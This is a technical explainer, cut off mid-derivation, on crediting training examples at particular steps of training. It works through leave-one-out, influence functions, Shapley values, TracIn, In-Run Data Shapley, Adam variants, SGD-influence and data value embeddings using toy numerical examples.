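# Crediting training examples at particular steps or stages of training

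## What does it mean to credit an example at a particular point in training?

Training-data attribution studies how much each training example contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Researchers use it to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on, trace unwanted behaviour to its sources and, in some proposals, decide how much to pay data owners. Most attribution methods give each example a single score, regardless of when training used it. A smaller group scores an example separately each time training uses it, so the same document can have one score early in a run and a different one late.

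### Training vocabulary

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them, but this illustration uses a model with one, θ, which is also its output. Each training example is a number y that the output should match. The *loss* measures how far off the model is on an example, here ½(θ − y)². The *gradient* is the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, here θ − y. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each training update moves θ the opposite way by the gradient times the *learning rate* η, replacing θ with θ − η(θ − y).

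Suppose the run starts at θ = 0 with η = 0.5 and goes through the examples 8, 4, 0 and 8, in that order. The first update takes θ from 0 to 4. The second leaves it there, because the model already outputs 4 and the gradient is zero. The third lowers θ to 2, and the fourth, which uses an example identical to the first, raises it to 5.

Real runs differ mainly in scale. Computing a gradient over the whole dataset at every update would take too much computation, so *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the *batch* (in the toy run, a batch of one). A full pass through the training set is an *epoch*. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 updates per epoch. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives a more realistic case, in which ResNet-50, an image classifier, trains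 on 1.28 million images for 90 epochs in batches of 256, which takes 450,000 updates. Each image enters 90 of those updates, and each time counts as one *use* of the image.

Engineers seldom hold the learning rate constant. A *learning-rate schedule* typically raises it over the first updates, a phase called *warmup*, and lowers it later. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Learning Rate Scheduling*, the reason for warmup is that the parameters start out random, so the early update directions may mean very little. Engineers also save copies of the parameters during training, called *checkpoints*.

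### Scores that ignore time

The simplest way to define an example's contribution is *leave-one-out* retraining, which means training the model again without the example. The contribution is the retrained model's loss on a target (a prediction one wants to explain) minus the loss of the model trained with the example. Throughout, a positive score means that the example, or one use of it, lowered the target loss. Some of the papers cited below give helpful examples negative scores, and those scores are converted here.

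In the toy case, let the target be the number 8. If we train on all four examples until θ minimises the average loss, θ ends at their mean, 5, and the target loss is 4.5. Without one of the eights, the mean is 4 and the target loss is 8, so the leave-one-out score of an eight is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) still calls removing an example and retraining the gold standard, but infeasible because it takes a new training run for every example. Two runs on the same data also end with different parameters if their starting parameters or data order differ, so a single comparison may reflect chance more than the example's effect. For their benchmark in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) retrained on 100 random subsets of the data, up to 100 times per subset,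 instead of using leave-one-out retraining.

The *influence function* avoids retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning from robust statistics. The idea is to give an example z slightly more weight in the training objective, work out with calculus how the best parameters would shift, and extrapolate from there to removing z altogether. With n training examples, the estimated effect is

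score(z) ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(target) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the two losses at the final parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how strongly the rest of the data resists a move in each direction. In the toy case H is 1, both gradients are 5 − 8 = −3, and the score is 9/4 = 2.25. The exact answer was 3.5. The estimate falls short because it stretches a formula for tiny changes over the removal of a quarter of the data. With 55,000 training images and a logistic regression classifier, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely.

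The derivation assumes that the final parameters minimise the training loss and that this loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that there may be no unique optimum and that people stop training before *convergence*, the state in which further updates barely change the loss. How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the disagreement between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Little of it came from numerical error, and most came from differences in what the two methods measure, such as whether retraining starts from scratch or from the finished model. On their reading, the influence function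 is a fairly accurate estimate of something narrower, namely what would change if one removed the example while keeping the network's predictions close to what they already were.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. To score an example, take a subset of the other examples, train one model on the subset alone and another on the subset plus the example, and record the gain in performance. Average these gains over all subsets of a given size, then average over the sizes. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, list four axioms that single this average out:

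- null player: an example that never changes performance scores zero;
- symmetry: examples with equal effects get equal scores;
- linearity: scores for a combination of performance measures combine in the same way;
- efficiency: the scores add up to the total performance.

Leave-one-out fails the last of these. If either of two identical examples could produce the whole effect alone, removing one changes nothing, so both get zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

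The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the value by sampling random orderings of the examples. Each ordering determines the sequence in which examples are added to the dataset, and a new model is trained after each addition. The orderings don't show which training update used which example. The score is an average over the learning procedure, but a user may care about one particular model. Wang and colleagues therefore developed In-Run Data Shapley, a version computed within a single training run.

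### Two identical copies

The toy run contains the number 8 twice, at update 1 and at update 4. The influence function gives both copies 2.25 because its formula depends on the example and the final parameters, but not on the step. Retraining-based Shapley values are also equal for the two copies, by symmetry.

If we repeat the run without the first 8, the parameter goes 0, 2, 1, 4.5, and the target loss ends at 6.125 instead of 4.5, so that copy reduced the final target loss by 1.625. If we leave out only the last 8, θ stays at 2 and the target loss is 18, so the last copy reduced it by 13.5, about eight times as much. The difference comes from order alone, not from failure to reach the optimum, because the actual run ended at θ = 5, exactly the minimiser that the formula assumes.

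A late example can count for less than an early one. If a schedule cuts the learning rate to 0.1 for the final update, the first copy scores 5.27 and the last scores 3.42.

A central objection to influence functions in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) is that they give identical copies of an example the same score, even when the copies are used at different points in training. The older theory assumes that the order of the data doesn't affect the result of training. This is a fair assumption for a strongly convex loss trained to convergence, since every order leads to the same minimum and identical copies should therefore get equal scores. But it is a poor assumption for a neural network whose training stops early.

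The difficulty grows when training has several *stages*, each with its own data or objective. Suppose a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, and we want to credit an example from the first. Bae and colleagues point out that computing an influence function on the pooled data means assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, but the second stage may have erased part of what the model learned in the first.

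A score that isn't tied to a particular training step can still be the right tool. Someone who downloads a published model usually has neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that people in this position should ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than what the example contributed. Their reference measurement compares the results of training the model a little further with and without the example. This is a sensible way to study the finished model, but it provides little information about the original training run.

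### Two clocks

Crediting an example at a particular point in training involves two times. The *time of use* is the update at which the example entered training. The *time of measurement* is the point at which someone assesses its effect, often but not always the end of the run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, call these the treatment step and the checkpoint step, and arrange their results in a grid with one row per time of use and one column per time of measurement. The grid for the toy run is small enough to show in full. Each entry is the target loss without that one use minus the target loss in the actual run, both measured after the same update.

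| Use | After update 1 | After update 2 | After update 3 | After update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at update 1 | 24 | 10 | 6.5 | 1.625 |
| 4 at update 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at update 3 | – | – | −10 | −2.5 |
| 8 at update 4 | – | – | – | 13.5 |

The lower left is empty because an example has no effect before it is used. Along the top row, the score shrinks from 24 to 1.625 because each later update halves the difference that the first update made to θ.

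Attribution methods differ in which part of this grid they estimate. Some estimate the last column, the effect of each use on the finished model. This effect is called trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO), and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use it in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* as the ground truth for methods that follow the course of a run. Others, including In-Run Data Shapley, estimate *local credit*, the effect of each use measured immediately afterward. These effects are in the cells on the diagonal (or next to it, depending on how a paper numbers its checkpoints). The diagonal entries add up to 27.5, which is exactly how far the target loss fell over the run, from 32 to 4.5. The last column adds up to 12.625, which has no such interpretation.

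Lesci and colleagues study whole rows. They measure how well the model predicts the text it trained on, so each row shows how memory of a batch fades or persists after the model trains on it.

However, a curve of influence over time doesn't have to be a row. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) remove an example from the entire run and measure the effects at successive points. Only the time of measurement varies, and each point on the curve reflects every use of the example up to then. In a separate experiment, they vary the time of use by removing examples only during short windows.

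### Dropping one use, dropping the example, moving it

Discussions of when data matter tend to conflate three questions. One is what would happen if a single use of an example were dropped and everything else in the run repeated. For the toy run, the answers are 1.625 for the first 8 and 13.5 for the last.

One can instead ask what would happen if the example were removed from every step that used it. Removing both eights leaves θ at 1 and raises the target loss by 20. The two single-use scores sum to only 15.125, because each was measured with the other copy still in place, which partly compensated for the removal. The same distinction applies in the ResNet-50 run between removing one of an image's 90 uses and removing all of them.

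One can also ask what would happen if the example were moved. Swapping the first 8 with the 0 at update 3 changes the order to 0, 4, 8, 8. The run then ends at θ = 6.5 and the target loss falls by 3.375. This figure is not in the grid, which describes deletions from the original run. Moving an example creates a different run, in which another example must also change places. A high score for a late use is therefore weak evidence that moving data later would help.

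Changing the question can change the rankings even without estimation error, and not only in toy examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define an influence score by the behaviour it explains, the intervention on the data and the process that turns the intervention into a new model. They tested this on small images of clothing with a convex classifier, where they could compute reference answers precisely. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings. Rankings also depended on the training process, and the one from a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the one from the inverse-Hessian formula. They did not vary when examples were used in training, but two step-level methods that disagree may likewise both be accurate but measure different things.

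These distinctions are hard to avoid in language-model pretraining. Wang and colleagues note that large language models often train for a single epoch, so a document is typically used only once. Unless the data contains exact copies, removing that use is then the same as removing the document, provided the rest of the run stays fixed. But the document's score depends on both its content and when it was used, without the averaging over early and late uses that an image used 90 times would get. It is therefore unclear whether the credit belongs to the document or to the document at that step.

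Inspecting one document in one run cannot separate the effect of its content from the effect of its timing, because the run shows the document at only one position. Random shuffling partly solves this problem. If documents are assigned to steps at random, Lesci and colleagues can compare average effects across batches and attribute systematic differences to timing. Their estimates apply only to batches and don't show what any single document would have done elsewhere in the run.

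## How is credit divided within a single update?

The shortest period over which we can credit an example is the single update that used it. Most updates combine a batch of examples, so we need a rule for dividing the resulting change in the target loss among them.

### TracIn

Pruthi and colleagues offered an early rule in 2020 with TracIn, which they introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Suppose the parameters stand at w_t and training moves them a small distance against the gradient of an example z. If the target's gradient points in a similar direction, the move also lowers the target loss, by roughly

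η_t ∇L(w_t, target) · ∇L(w_t, z).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The ideal version of TracIn sums this quantity over every update that used z. In the toy run from the previous section, with the number 8 as the target, the four uses score 32, 0, −8 and 18.

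The ideal version is difficult to use because it needs a separate gradient for each example at each update, whereas ordinary training computes only the batch's combined gradient. According to Wang and colleagues, the practical version, TracIn-CP, computes the gradients of the whole training set at a few saved checkpoints. It assumes that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints.

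This shortcut ignores when each example was used. An example's gradient at a checkpoint describes what the example would do to the model at that point, regardless of when training used it. Identical copies have identical gradients at every checkpoint, so they always get the same score. In the toy run, a checkpoint after update 3 gives both eights a score of 18, although the ideal version gives them 32 and 18. Wang and colleagues add that TracIn-CP's results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints, and that the original implementation covered only the network's last layer to save memory.

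### One update as a game

In-Run Data Shapley goes back to the actual uses. Wang and colleagues treat each update as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. If only a subset S of the batch took part, the parameters would move to

w(S) = w_t − η_t Σ ∇L(w_t, z), summing over z in S,

and the value of S is the amount by which this one move lowers the target loss:

U_t(S) = L(w_t, target) − L(w(S), target).

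This is called the *local utility*. The starting parameters, the choice of batch and any other randomness stay as they were in the real run, so each subset has a single value. Training usually averages the gradients in a batch, and the formula includes the division by batch size in η_t, so leaving an example out doesn't give the remaining ones more weight.

An example's score for the update is its Shapley value in this game, the average of what it adds to subsets of the other examples. Nobody has to retrain anything, but a batch of 16 has 65,536 subsets. To avoid going through them, Wang and colleagues use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Write g for the target's gradient at w_t, g_z for the gradient of example z, G for the sum of the gradients in S, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the target loss. (The H in the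 influence function came from the training loss instead.) Then

U_t(S) ≈ η_t g·G − ½ η_t² GᵀHG.

If we keep only the first term, an example adds the same amount to every subset it joins. The average is then that same amount:

first-order score = η_t g·g_z.

The ideal version of TracIn assigns exactly this credit to the use, so it is also a Shapley value for an update so small that the examples in it don't affect one another's contributions.

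The curvature term brings in those effects. Multiplied out for the whole batch, GᵀHG contains one term for each example by itself and two equal terms for each pair. The Shapley value splits each pair's terms evenly between the two members, which leaves

second-order score = η_t g·g_z − ½ η_t² g_zᵀ H Σ g_j, summing over all j in the batch.

Near-duplicates in a batch usually lower one another's scores, because they move the parameters in the same direction and each further copy reduces the target loss by less. Wang and colleagues describe this as spreading value over similar copies in the training set. However, the sum in the formula covers only the current batch. A copy used in another batch affects the score only indirectly, by changing the parameters that later updates start from.

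Wang and colleagues define the utility of the whole run as the sum of the local utilities. By the linearity axiom, an example's Shapley value for the whole run is the sum of its values for the individual updates, with zero for any update that didn't use it. The method therefore computes a score for each example at every step before it computes the example's total.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, w = 1, with a target loss of w²/2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The target loss has gradient 1 and second derivative 1. The batch has two examples, A with gradient 2 and B with gradient 1.

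Using A alone moves w to 0.8 and lowers the target loss from 0.5 to 0.32, a reduction of 0.18. Using B alone moves w to 0.9 and lowers the loss by 0.095. Using both moves w to 0.7 and lowers the loss by 0.255, which is less than the two separate reductions combined because the loss flattens as w approaches zero.

A contributes 0.18 if it joins first and 0.255 − 0.095 = 0.16 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.17. B contributes 0.095 if it joins first and 0.075 if it joins after A, so its Shapley value is 0.085.

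| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction when used alone | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.275 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.255 |
| First-order score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second-order score | 0.17 | 0.085 | 0.255 |

The first-order scores overstate the total reduction by 0.045. The second-order formula subtracts 0.005 × 2 × 3 = 0.03 from A's score and 0.005 × 1 × 3 = 0.015 from B's. The corrected total is exact only because the target loss is quadratic. With a neural network, some error remains.

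A would score 0.18 if it were the only example in the batch, but if the batch contained two copies of A, each would score 0.16.

### Computing the scores during training

The formulas still seem to need each example's own gradient. Wang and colleagues avoid this with what they call the *ghost dot-product*, adapted from a technique for training models privately. Training computes gradients by *backpropagation*, which works backwards through the network's layers. For a linear layer, this pass already yields two vectors per example: the layer's input a, and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the table of all products of an entry of a with an entry of b. The dot product of two such tables has a simple form:

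(gradient of example 1) · (gradient of example 2) = (a₁·a₂)(b₁·b₂).

In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each gradient has a million entries, but computing the right-hand side takes only two dot products of vectors of length 1,000. Adding the results over the layers gives the full dot product without storing any example's full gradient.

In text, each example has a separate pair of vectors for every token (a word or piece of a word), so with T tokens the trick saves memory only in layers with more than 2T² weights. That is about 2.1 million weights at the 1,024-token length that Wang and colleagues used. In smaller layers, forming the per-example gradients uses less memory and still takes only one backward pass.

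The target example goes through the same backward pass as the batch, and the parameter update then leaves it out. Second-order scores need one more pass, to multiply H by the batch's summed gradient. One is enough because this product is the same for every example in the batch. Wang and colleagues measured the cost while training GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 graphics processor:

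| Method | Examples per second | Share of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 100% |
| First-order scores, ghost | 70.5 | 93% |
| Second-order scores, ghost | 34.4 | 45% |
| First-order scores, direct | 4.2 | 6% |
| Second-order scores, direct | 1.8 | 2% |

First-order scores therefore add almost no training time, while second-order scores roughly double it. The ghost versions run 17 to 19 times as fast as the direct ones, although the paper's text reports a speedup of more than 30 times.

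This efficiency requires the target to exist before training starts. A public benchmark or a fixed validation set meets this requirement, and linearity allows a whole set of targets because their scores add up. But someone who wants to know why a deployed model produced a particular answer usually has the question only after training. For that case, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them, as TracIn-CP does, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which checkpoints to choose.

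Another option is to save a compressed version of each example's gradient during training, as *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) does, and use it to estimate dot products later. This added 2.6% to the time for fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. Both runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full model, so the figures may not carry over to pretraining. The first-order score multiplies the example's gradient at step t by the target's gradient at the same parameters, so scoring a target that turns up later still requires a saved copy of the model from step t.

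### How accurate and useful are the scores?

The Taylor expansion of the loss and the Shapley values that follow from it are separate approximations, and each needs checking. To test the first, Wang and colleagues drew random subsets of GPT-2 batches and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. In the 2024 version of their paper, the relative error was generally below 10% for the first-order formula and below 4% for the second-order one, after discarding the most extreme fifth of the errors. In the published version, the rank correlation was above 0.94 for the first-order formula (1 would mean identical rankings), and the second-order term brought no notable improvement.

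Wang and colleagues estimated the exact Shapley values for one update of GPT-2, at iteration 3,500 with a batch of 16, using 1,000 random orderings of the batch. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the maximum in their training runs, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the values from the formulas. The correlation fell to 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.005, which is far above normal for pretraining. A drop is expected because the formulas are approximations that assume small steps. At ordinary learning rates, the first-order score, which is quick to compute, seems good enough for ranking examples within an update.

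The main evidence on whether the scores are useful comes from data filtering. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 iterations on text from the Pile, a large public corpus that had already been through several rounds of cleaning. They scored each piece of text against the Pile's validation set, and about 16% of the pieces had negative second-order scores. Many of these were plainly bad, such as blank documents, strings of meaningless numbers and junk from web crawling. Others looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these scored negatively only because they differed from the validation text.

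They then removed the pieces with negative scores and trained a new model on the rest. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations than the original, whether the scores were first-order or second-order. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less. This reduction alone doesn't make up for the compute used in scoring, since the scoring run lasted 20,000 iterations and the new run only 10,000. The method would save compute overall if several later runs used the filtered data or if a small model's scores could be used to filter data for a large one.

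This experiment supports using the scores to find bad text in bulk. It gives much weaker support for any single document's score, because it removed tens of thousands of pieces at once and measured only the combined effect.

Results on a smaller task were more modest. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 images, a tenth of them mislabelled, and measured how often each method ranked a mislabelled image below a correctly labelled one, where guessing gives 0.5. In-Run Data Shapley reached 0.68, ahead of influence functions at 0.65 and retraining-based Data Shapley at 0.58, but behind a simple nearest-neighbour method at 0.76. Training on the top-scoring 20% of the images gave no better accuracy than training on a random 20%, but training on the top-scoring 60% gave accuracy about two percentage points higher than a random 60%.

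### What changes with Adam

The derivation assumes plain SGD, but most language models, including the GPT-2 models Wang and colleagues trained, are trained with Adam or a close relative. They used the SGD formula as a stand-in, which weakens the accounting because the scores divide up an SGD update, not the one actually applied.

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first, m, averages the gradient, with weight β₁ on the old average and 1 − β₁ on the new gradient. The second, v, does the same for the squared gradient with its own weight. The update moves each parameter by η times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The SGD derivation does not hold for Adam because the batch's gradients also enter the denominator, so their effects no longer add up, and because part of every update comes from gradients of earlier batches.

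Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, deal with the denominator by expanding it around its value at the previous step and dropping the smaller terms. With A = √v + ε from the previous step, the score becomes

score ≈ η_t g·(c₁m/A) + η_t g·(c₂g_z/A),

where m is the previous average gradient and the divisions are entry by entry. The constants c₁ and c₂ approach β₁ and 1 − β₁ as training goes on. The second term is the SGD score with each parameter rescaled, so that parameters with a record of large gradients count for less. It is still a dot product with g_z, which means that the ghost method works again. On GPT-2 Small, training with these scores ran at 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

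The first term is harder to justify. It depends only on the optimiser's history, so it is the same for every example in the batch. Even an example with a gradient of zero, which adds nothing to the update, would receive it. This doesn't change rankings within a batch, but it affects comparisons between steps, which time-indexed methods are designed to make.

The idea of local credit also has a problem, because an example's gradient keeps affecting later updates. At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, the gradient enters the running average with weight 0.1, which falls to 0.09 at the next update, then 0.081, and so on. Nine-tenths of its total weight therefore falls on updates after the one that used the example. The formula credits this delayed effect to the examples in those later batches.

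Ding and colleagues report a correlation above 0.99 between their scores and the actual effect of one-step Adam updates. It is less clear how badly the SGD formula does as a substitute, because they report correlations of 0.11, 0.74 and 0.84 in different places. The 0.84 figure comes from the most direct test, which compares SGD-based scores with the effects of Adam updates within a single run.

They also computed retraining-based Shapley values under both optimisers, found a correlation of only 0.06, and concluded that an example's value depends on the optimiser. That may well be true, but such values are noisy even when the optimiser stays the same. Without the correlation between two repeats under one optimiser, we can't tell whether the 0.06 reflects noise or a real difference.

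Evidence from a search task is also mixed. Ding and colleagues wrote a test text that repeated part of a training passage, then ranked about 1,000 training passages by their contribution to that text. The true source came 166th on average with SGD-based scores and between third and fourth with Adam-based ones. Yet in a similar test by Wang and colleagues, also on a model trained with a version of Adam, SGD-based scores ranked the true source first among 320,000. SGD-based scores therefore seem to be an adequate substitute in some settings but not in others, and neither paper establishes why.

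### What the total measures

In the toy run, the local credits add up to 27.5, the actual drop in the target loss. By the efficiency axiom, the same holds for larger batches, as long as the Taylor error is small and the formula matches the optimiser.

An example's credit does not predict what would happen without that example. Wang and colleagues describe the whole-run utility of a subset as the change in loss if training used only that subset. That overstates what the utility measures, because each local utility starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced. For example, the local credits of the two eights sum to 24 + 13.5 = 37.5, but the target loss started at 32 and can't fall below zero. If we train on the two eights alone, skipping the other updates, θ goes from 0 to 4 to 6 and the loss falls by 30. The sum is too high because the last 8 gets credit for reversing the increase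 in loss that the 0 caused at update 3, which doesn't occur in a run with only the eights.

The 37.5 also doesn't match the effect of removing both eights from the original run, which was 20. For single uses, the ranking can even reverse. The first 8 has more local credit than the last but a much smaller effect on the finished model.

Wang and colleagues chose this target because they wanted to explain one particular model. They add that retraining-based Shapley values vary from one set of retraining runs to the next, and that it is unclear whether each smaller subset should keep the full dataset's learning rate or get its own. Scores from a single run avoid these problems because they treat the run's random choices as fixed. Wang and colleagues accept that retraining is still the better standard for judging data quality independently of any particular run.

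This is a good argument for studying the actual run, but it doesn't settle how to divide credit within it. Wang and colleagues also argue that the Shapley axioms remove the ambiguity over which attribution framework to use, since only one division of credit satisfies them. But the axioms apply only after someone has defined the game. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, similarly argue that the results of Shapley methods for data depend on many decisions by the practitioner, and that this threatens the fairness the axioms are supposed to ensure. In In-Run Data Shapley, one important decision is to treat every update as a separate game.

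Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0, and the target output is 1. One update raises u to 1 and a later one raises v to 1, each using a single example. The first update leaves the output at 0, so its example gets no credit. The second raises the output to 1, so its example gets all the credit, although its update would have achieved nothing without the first. If we treat the whole run as one game, the loss falls only when both examples are used, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms and add up to the same total loss reduction, but the step-by-step version gives no credit for preparing the model to benefit from later data.

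## How does one use of an example affect the final model?

An update can matter because of what it makes possible later. In the two-parameter example above, step-by-step accounting gave the first update no credit, but dropping either update alone changes the final output from 1 to 0. To credit a use of an example for this kind of preparation, we have to follow its effect to the end of the run.

### Rerunning training without one use

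TSLOO, the effect of a single use on the finished model, compares the actual run with one that differs in a single place. Suppose update s used example z. The comparison run starts from the same parameters and goes through the same batches at the same learning rates, but leaves z out of update s. If the actual run ends at θ_T and the comparison run at θ′_T, then

TSLOO = L(θ′_T, target) − L(θ_T, target).

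The rest of batch s keeps its original weight, and any uses of z in other epochs stay in.

Measuring the effect of every use exactly requires repeating the rest of training once per use, and the ResNet-50 run mentioned earlier has about 115 million uses. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this kind of comparison run, and a way to estimate its outcome, in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Their formal definition drops the example from every update that would have used it, which is equivalent to dropping a single use only when training lasts one epoch. But their estimate handles one use at a time, and later work, including *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), credits them with the question of how a single use affects the final model.

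*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* also points out that the comparison assumes dropping one use of an example changes the course of training but not the data that come later. This is reasonable for a fixed collection of text, but not for a model whose own behaviour affects what it trains on next.

### Following a small change through the run

Hara and colleagues' estimate, SGD-influence, starts at the update that used z. That update subtracted η_s g_z from the parameters, where g_z is the gradient of z at that moment and η_s again includes the division by batch size. Without z, this subtraction doesn't happen, so the comparison run is ahead by

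δ_s = η_s g_z.

The next update uses the same batch in both runs but computes the gradients at slightly different parameters. For a small shift δ, the batch's summed gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's summed loss. The update subtracts η times that change, which turns the shift into δ − ηHδ. The same thing happens at every later update:

δ_t = (I − η_t H_t) δ_{t−1}.

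Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. At the end of the run, the remaining shift changes the target loss by roughly its dot product with the target's gradient at the final parameters, so

score = ∇L(θ_T, target) · (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) η_s g_z.

In the toy run, H is 1 and η is 0.5, so each later update halves the shift. Dropping the first use of 8 shifts θ by −4, and three halvings reduce this to −0.5. The target's gradient at the end is 5 − 8 = −3, and multiplying it by the remaining shift gives a score of 1.5.

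| Use | Shift when dropped | Shift left at the end | Estimated score | TSLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at update 1 | −4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 4 at update 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at update 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |
| 8 at update 4 | −3 | −3 | 9 | 13.5 |

The shifts are exact because the toy loss is quadratic. The error comes entirely from the last step, which treats the target loss as a straight line. This error is largest for the last 8, where the remaining shift is largest. In a neural network, the curvature changes with the parameters, and every later update adds some error.

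Carrying a separate shift forward for every use would be slow, so Hara and colleagues start from the target's gradient at the end of the run and apply the factors in reverse order. The vector they have at update t describes how a small shift just after that update would change the final loss. The score of each example z in the batch is the dot product of this vector with η_t g_z. In the toy run, the vector goes from −3 to −1.5, −0.75 and −0.375, and multiplying these numbers by the shifts in the second column gives the estimated scores.

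One backward pass therefore scores every use of an example in the run, for one target. The pass doesn't build the matrix H, because software can compute the product of H and a vector directly. However, it needs the parameters from every update, which for a large model means saving an enormous number of copies.

Hara and colleagues tested the estimate on income records, newsgroup posts and handwritten digits, using 200 training examples for each. They reran training without each example in turn and ranked the examples by their effect on validation loss. They compared this true ranking with the estimated one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For logistic regression, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a small neural network, it was 0.75 on the income records and 0.45 on the other two tasks.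 Influence functions did worse on all three, at 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27. The reruns dropped each example from every epoch, so they tested the sum of an example's scores, not the score of any single use.

### How long the effect lasts

The factor I − ηH determines how much of the shift from an early use survives later updates. For a single parameter with learning rate η = 0.1 and curvature H = 1, each later update multiplies the shift by 0.9, so 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 of it remains after 10 updates and 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 after 50. If the curvature is 0.01, the factor is 0.999 and about 0.95 of the shift remains after 50 updates.

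A network has both steep and flat directions. If dropping a use shifts the parameters equally along a steep direction and a flat one, then 50 updates later the shift in the flat direction is about 185 times as large as the shift in the steep one. The effect of an early use therefore persists mainly in flat directions, where later updates barely correct it. How much this affects a particular target depends on the target's gradient. If the target resembles most of the training data, its loss will probably be flat in the same directions, and the remaining shift will hardly affect it. An early use has a better chance of a lasting effect on an unusual target that depends on something the later data seldom involve.

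How much of a shift survives depends on the learning rate as well as the number of later updates. At curvature 1, about 0.5% of a shift survives 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.1, but about 61% survives if a schedule has cut the rate to 0.01. However, a use at the lower rate also starts with a shift only a tenth as large. A shift can also grow, because the loss of a neural network curves downward in some directions. At a curvature of −0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, it grows by about 5% in 50 updates. So the age of a use doesn't determine its importance, and in one pretraining run Wang and colleagues found high scores both at the very start and near the end.

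Local credit misses all of this because it measures the loss right after the update. In an extreme case, we can double the toy loss to (θ − y)² for both the training examples and the target. The curvature is then 2, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the factor 1 − 0.5 × 2 is zero. Each update moves θ to the current example and erases the effect of earlier updates, so θ goes from 0 to 8, 4, 0 and 8. The first 8 lowers the target loss from 64 to 0, so its local credit is 64. The model ends at 8 with or without it, so its TSLOO is zero.

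SGD-influence also fails in this run. Without the last 8, the model would end at 0, so that use has a TSLOO of 64. But the final model fits the target perfectly, so the target's gradient is zero and the formula gives every use a score of zero. A first-order estimate based on a target's loss will miss even a use that matters a great deal if the model has learned that target completely.

### Data value embedding

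Hara and colleagues' backward pass has to start again for each new target. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues avoid this by calculating the part of the score that doesn't depend on the target. They call it the *data value embedding* of a use:

embedding_s(z) = (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1} H_{s+1}) η_s g_z.

This is the shift that remains at the end of the run. For the toy run, the embeddings are −0.5, 0, 1 and −3, shown in the third column of the table. If someone later asks about the target 0 instead of 8, the target's gradient is 5, and multiplying each embedding by 5 gives scores of −2.5, 0, 5 and −15 without another pass through training.

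To compute the embeddings, Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with an approximation built from gradients. For a batch of examples j, the approximate Hessian turns a shift δ into the sum of (g_j · δ) g_j. It therefore acts only along the gradients of the examples in the batch, and more strongly where the shift overlaps with them. Whatever a later update removes from the shift would itself have travelled to the end of the run, as a multiple of the later example's embedding. Collecting these terms gives

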